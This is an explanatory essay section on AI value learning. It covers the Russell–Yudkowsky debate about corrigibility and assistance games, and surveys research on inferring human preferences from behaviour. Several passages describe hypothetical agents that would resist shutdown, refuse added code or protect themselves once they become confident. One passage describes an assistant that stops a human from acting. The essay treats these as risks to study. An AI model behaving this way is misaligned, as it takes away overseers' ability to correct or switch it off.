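Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that bad priors are the root of the problem but still considers Yudkowsky's argument a good one. In his account, many researchers doubt that anyone will find a procedure that learns human values correctly, even from unlimited data. They became interested in corrigibility because it might make such a procedure unnecessary. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about the reward function doesn't remove the need for one. Once the agent has taken in all the evidence, the outcome depends entirely on whether its learning procedure gives the right answer in the limit.

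Christiano thinks one can remain optimistic about uncertainty by believing either that the limit is far away or that researchers can solve the other difficulties of value learning. After a discussion with Russell, he understood Russell to hold a version of the first view. On this view, learning values correctly may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that at every stage people would be happy for machines to optimise the best current estimate of human values. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI automates much of the cognitive science. Vendrov agrees that even a stopgap would be valuable, because it would let people deploy more capable systems safely and give them more time for other work.

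The plan depends on people being able to improve the machines' priors as the science advances. If Yudkowsky is right, a capable agent would resist such changes unless its prior already treats discoveries in cognitive science as evidence about what people want.

Christiano is less worried than Yudkowsky about some of the outcomes. He thinks realistic uncertainty about human preferences is very unlikely to lead an AI to murder everyone, because people so obviously object to it. He also thinks an agent might learn that people want it to be corrigible, in which case fully updated deference wouldn't be much of a problem. Corrigibility would then be one of the preferences the agent learns, whereas in the off-switch game it results from the agent's uncertainty.

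### Where Russell and Yudkowsky still disagree

Alexander's essay includes an exchange in which Russell tells Yudkowsky that he thinks the argument misunderstands his proposal. Russell says an agent would become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. His agent would start with a weak prior and converge gradually. As long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, which can happen well before it is certain. He says the agent can foresee that moment and will protect itself in the meantime.

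Russell also fits the sixth policy into the off-switch game by treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the proposed action. If the agent isn't sure that the human would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it will announce the plan and wait for her answer. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. Russell's reply covers the observing, but the sixth policy also has the agent act on what it has learned, and by then it has little uncertainty left to give it a reason to ask.

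Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a small error would matter, and neither offers a proof. Russell considers a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is "0.1% different", meaning that an agent maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. That would probably be far better than people could manage alone. Alexander had written that the argument against deference applies even to a function that is 0.1% off. The two statements are compatible. Russell's percentage measures how much people lose when the agent maximises the wrong function, and a small difference between two functions does not guarantee a small loss. A function could match a person's values almost everywhere but leave out one thing she needs, and have an optimum she would hate. Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind. He predicts that any learning rule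 people can currently state would produce a function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree more about the worth of learning human values instead of writing them down. Russell compares learning them to writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that finding one would be progress.

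Another dispute concerns whether anyone could build such an agent. Alexander wrote that no one knows how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that even AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses an old-fashioned search tree. Yudkowsky conceded that researchers can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but said they don't know how to give such a system a goal about real paperclips rather than webcam images of them.

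Alexander concludes that the main disagreement is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that no one can correct. He thinks everything Russell says makes sense if it couldn't, and everything Yudkowsky says makes sense if it could. But Yudkowsky would not consider corrigibility solved even if Russell were right about learning. A perfect learning rule would produce an agent that no one needed to shut down, but the agent still wouldn't let anyone shut it down, or let the programmers add a line of code they had left out.

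## Theorems and experiments on learning values from behaviour, and researchers' verdicts

Whether an agent ends up with the wrong values depends partly on how much a person's behaviour reveals about her values. Several researchers have proved that it reveals very little without a model of the person, so the source of that model matters a great deal.

### One behaviour, several sets of preferences

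Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every day, although there is a lift. She may prefer the stairs and choose what she likes best, prefer the lift and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preference and follow the rule "take the stairs". All three explanations predict exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). If R and a sensible planner fit what she does, then −R fits equally well with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. A reward function of zero also fits, with a planner that produces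 the same behaviour whatever the reward function. Any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner.

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the agent can predict the person perfectly. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

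When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward function R and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R. The explanation without preferences is close to the shortest possible, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour and this one contains almost nothing else.

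A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this extra detail to make the sensible explanation longer than the degenerate ones, but they leave this as a conjecture because no one has a formal definition of "sensible".

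People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones would be enough. Their theorem shows that designers can't leave the agent to work out the whole human model from behaviour. This doesn't refute Russell's proposal, since an assistance game always includes a human model.

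### The need for a model of mistakes

Christiano had described a similar gap in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is an idealised form of ambitious value learning, the attempt to learn one reward function good enough for a very capable system to maximise in every situation. The problem is "easy" only in comparison with the one real systems face, with far less data and computing power, and Christiano considered even this version wide open.

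An agent that copied the table would do only as well as the person. To run a company better than she could, it would have to know which of her choices reflect what she wants and which are errors. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning doesn't supply such a model, because it selects models for predictive accuracy, and a model can predict someone's mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. He thinks a crude model of error is adequate for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

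### How accurate the human model has to be

Any model of human behaviour that designers write down will be wrong in places. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford have studied how much such errors matter. In their set-up, a person with true reward function R* produces behaviour by some rule g, while the agent assumes a different rule f. Given unlimited data, the agent infers a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate ask how close R is to R*.

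Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model of people as perfectly optimal tolerates no error. The noisily rational model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in the off-switch game, tolerates some. An agent using this model can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank every course of action correctly. If the agent only needs to identify the best course of action, the person only has to take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally.

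None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait) or a wrong belief about how actions change the world. But the 2022 paper counted any difference in ranking as a failure, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all courses of action identically. They showed that if the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

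A made-up example shows how this can happen. A woman doesn't care whether she is in the kitchen, and a reward one step later is worth 0.91 as much to her. The agent assumes 0.90. It could explain her indifference with a reward function that gives 900 for entering the kitchen, −100 for each further step there, and −1,000 for leaving. At 0.90 these amounts cancel, whether she stays or leaves. At her real rate, the penalties for staying forever total about 1,011, so going in to stay is worth about −111. If designers later corrected the discount rate but kept the reward function, the agent would try to keep her out of a room she doesn't mind. Multiplying all the amounts by a thousand would explain her behaviour equally well and make the error a thousand times larger.

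Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging, partly because a person with very weak preferences acts almost at random, whichever option they prefer. A slight error can therefore reverse the preferences inferred from that behaviour.

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the observed behaviour, but a reasonable prior would probably reject the elaborate charges in the kitchen example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one stays in the set, but Yudkowsky's argument is about the case in which designers have left it out.

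### An experiment on learning human biases

In the late 2010s, some researchers suggested that a neural network could learn people's biases from data, so no one would have to specify them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested the idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. An agent that attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

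The experiment used simulated people who moved around small grids, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these demonstrators planned optimally, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types. A network learned how a demonstrator planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

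| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with the true rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a near-optimal planner | 85.0–86.4% |
| Learn the biases with no such start | −3.9% to 2.6% |

Using a network to learn a demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required assuming that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also required either some tasks with known rewards or a starting assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

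One version without the near-optimal start supports Christiano's point about accuracy. It predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with about 64% for the same method with that start. But the rewards it inferred scored only 2.6%, which made them almost worthless.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned versions about 87%. The full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact planner scored under 9% on two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9% overall. Better networks might narrow the gap, but they wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption. The experiment involved no real people, whose biases may differ from one task to another.

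### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only in very small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their method extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program Russell had cited in his reply to Alexander.

A human and an agent build a house together in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each incorrect change. A standard learning algorithm failed at this task because most of the agent's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the agent only for its own moves helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous,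 because the agent might stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The agent built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight human models for training the agent. Models that assumed people were close to optimal predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. These models finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best assistants came from models that imitated recorded players and added some planning. These results support the view that the human model matters, and show that a useful one for a narrow task can be built from 18 recorded games.

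With the model they chose, a simulated human working alone needed 245 building actions. An assistant that predicted human moves, much as autocomplete does, reduced this to 240, one that imitated an expert helper to 241, and AssistanceZero to 179. Sixteen people then played with the assistants and rated their helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

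The comparison with current training methods is incomplete. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine games of expert help. The study also did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF is hard to apply here because people cannot easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

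The experiment provides little evidence about shutdown, because players can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, and no one can switch the agent off. The test houses were new to the agent, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and the scoring rule was correct. The agent therefore never faced a person whose goal it could not represent, the case that worries Carey and Yudkowsky.

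Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. The simulated user would then be the model of human behaviour, which would be misspecified if it differed systematically from real users.

### Russell's expanding prior

To guard against a bad prior, Russell proposes using one that never rules out a hypothesis and expands when its simple hypotheses fail. In Shah's summary, the agent might eventually consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter programs.

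Shah thinks this could work in principle, but worries that it may require too much computation and is unsure how it would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wants more research on both problems. Changing preferences are a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a machine can cause the change. Russell's example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks make users' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict.

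The theorems suggest a further difficulty. The prior expands when its hypotheses predict behaviour badly, but the hypotheses that a person has reward function R, has −R, or has no preferences at all can predict it equally well. If the prior covers only reward functions, it relies on a human model fixed by the designers. If it also covers human models, favouring short programs won't identify the right one, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

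Russell wants AI researchers to work with psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists on the human model, and Christiano reports that he thinks cognitive science might keep pace with AI. Russell also acknowledges that there is a lot to explain. People are usually in the middle of some larger plan and never consider most of the actions open to them, so what they don't do is weak evidence of what they don't want. A person's preferences during an experience may also differ from her preferences when she remembers it. In his 2015 essay, Christiano thought cognitive science might solve the problem, but that cognitive scientists were more likely to reply that the question "wasn't well defined".

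### Shah's assessment of the agenda

Shah reviewed this research in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that he compiled and partly wrote. He concluded that ambitious value learning looks very difficult, and questioned whether it is necessary. The usual argument for it is that people could exploit a superintelligent system unless it maximised some utility function, so designers can influence it only by getting that function right. Shah replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a point for whatever the system happens to do, so nothing follows from the argument about the systems people will actually build.

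He thinks that if AI systems pursue dangerous goals, it will be because people built them to pursue goals. In his view, people could instead build systems that follow human norms, that try to do what people want and accept correction, or that provide narrow services and keep one another in check. He presented these views as impressions and expected many researchers to disagree.

He also argued that any method meant to produce good long-term outcomes needs continuing feedback from people and some assumption about how to interpret their mistakes. An assistance game provides the feedback as long as the agent has something to learn, but the assumption has to come from the agent's model of the human.

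In his 2019 newsletter on *Human Compatible*, Shah agreed with much of the book but objected to its picture of how AI would develop. Russell expected very capable AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, in areas such as language understanding and planning at different levels of detail, while Shah could imagine it coming from learning alone. That would bring problems that a correct objective doesn't solve, such as inner alignment, which means ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for and not another that produced similar behaviour in training.

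Shah's forecast has mostly proved correct. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method in 2025 as training a network on large amounts of data, then on examples of good responses, and then by RLHF or a variant. Developers still relied on large-scale learning in late 2026. Some techniques invented since 2019 might count as the breakthroughs Russell had in mind, but language understanding came mainly from training large networks on a lot of text. Shah's worry about inner alignment therefore applies to assistance games too, since a network trained to play one could acquire some goal other than the human's payoff.

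Shah later argued in favour of assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), written with Russell and other colleagues. The paper compares agents in these games with systems that first learn a reward function and then maximise it. An agent in an assistance game learns and acts at the same time, so it can plan around what it expects to find out. For example, if it has to bake a pie for someone who is too busy to say which filling she wants, it can make the dough now and ask about the filling later.

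He was making a narrower claim than before, without withdrawing his earlier ones. The paper also showed, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, that the agent's task reduces to a standard problem of acting under uncertainty once the human's way of behaving is fixed. This still requires a model of that behaviour, which Shah had called "extremely hard to get completely right" the year before.
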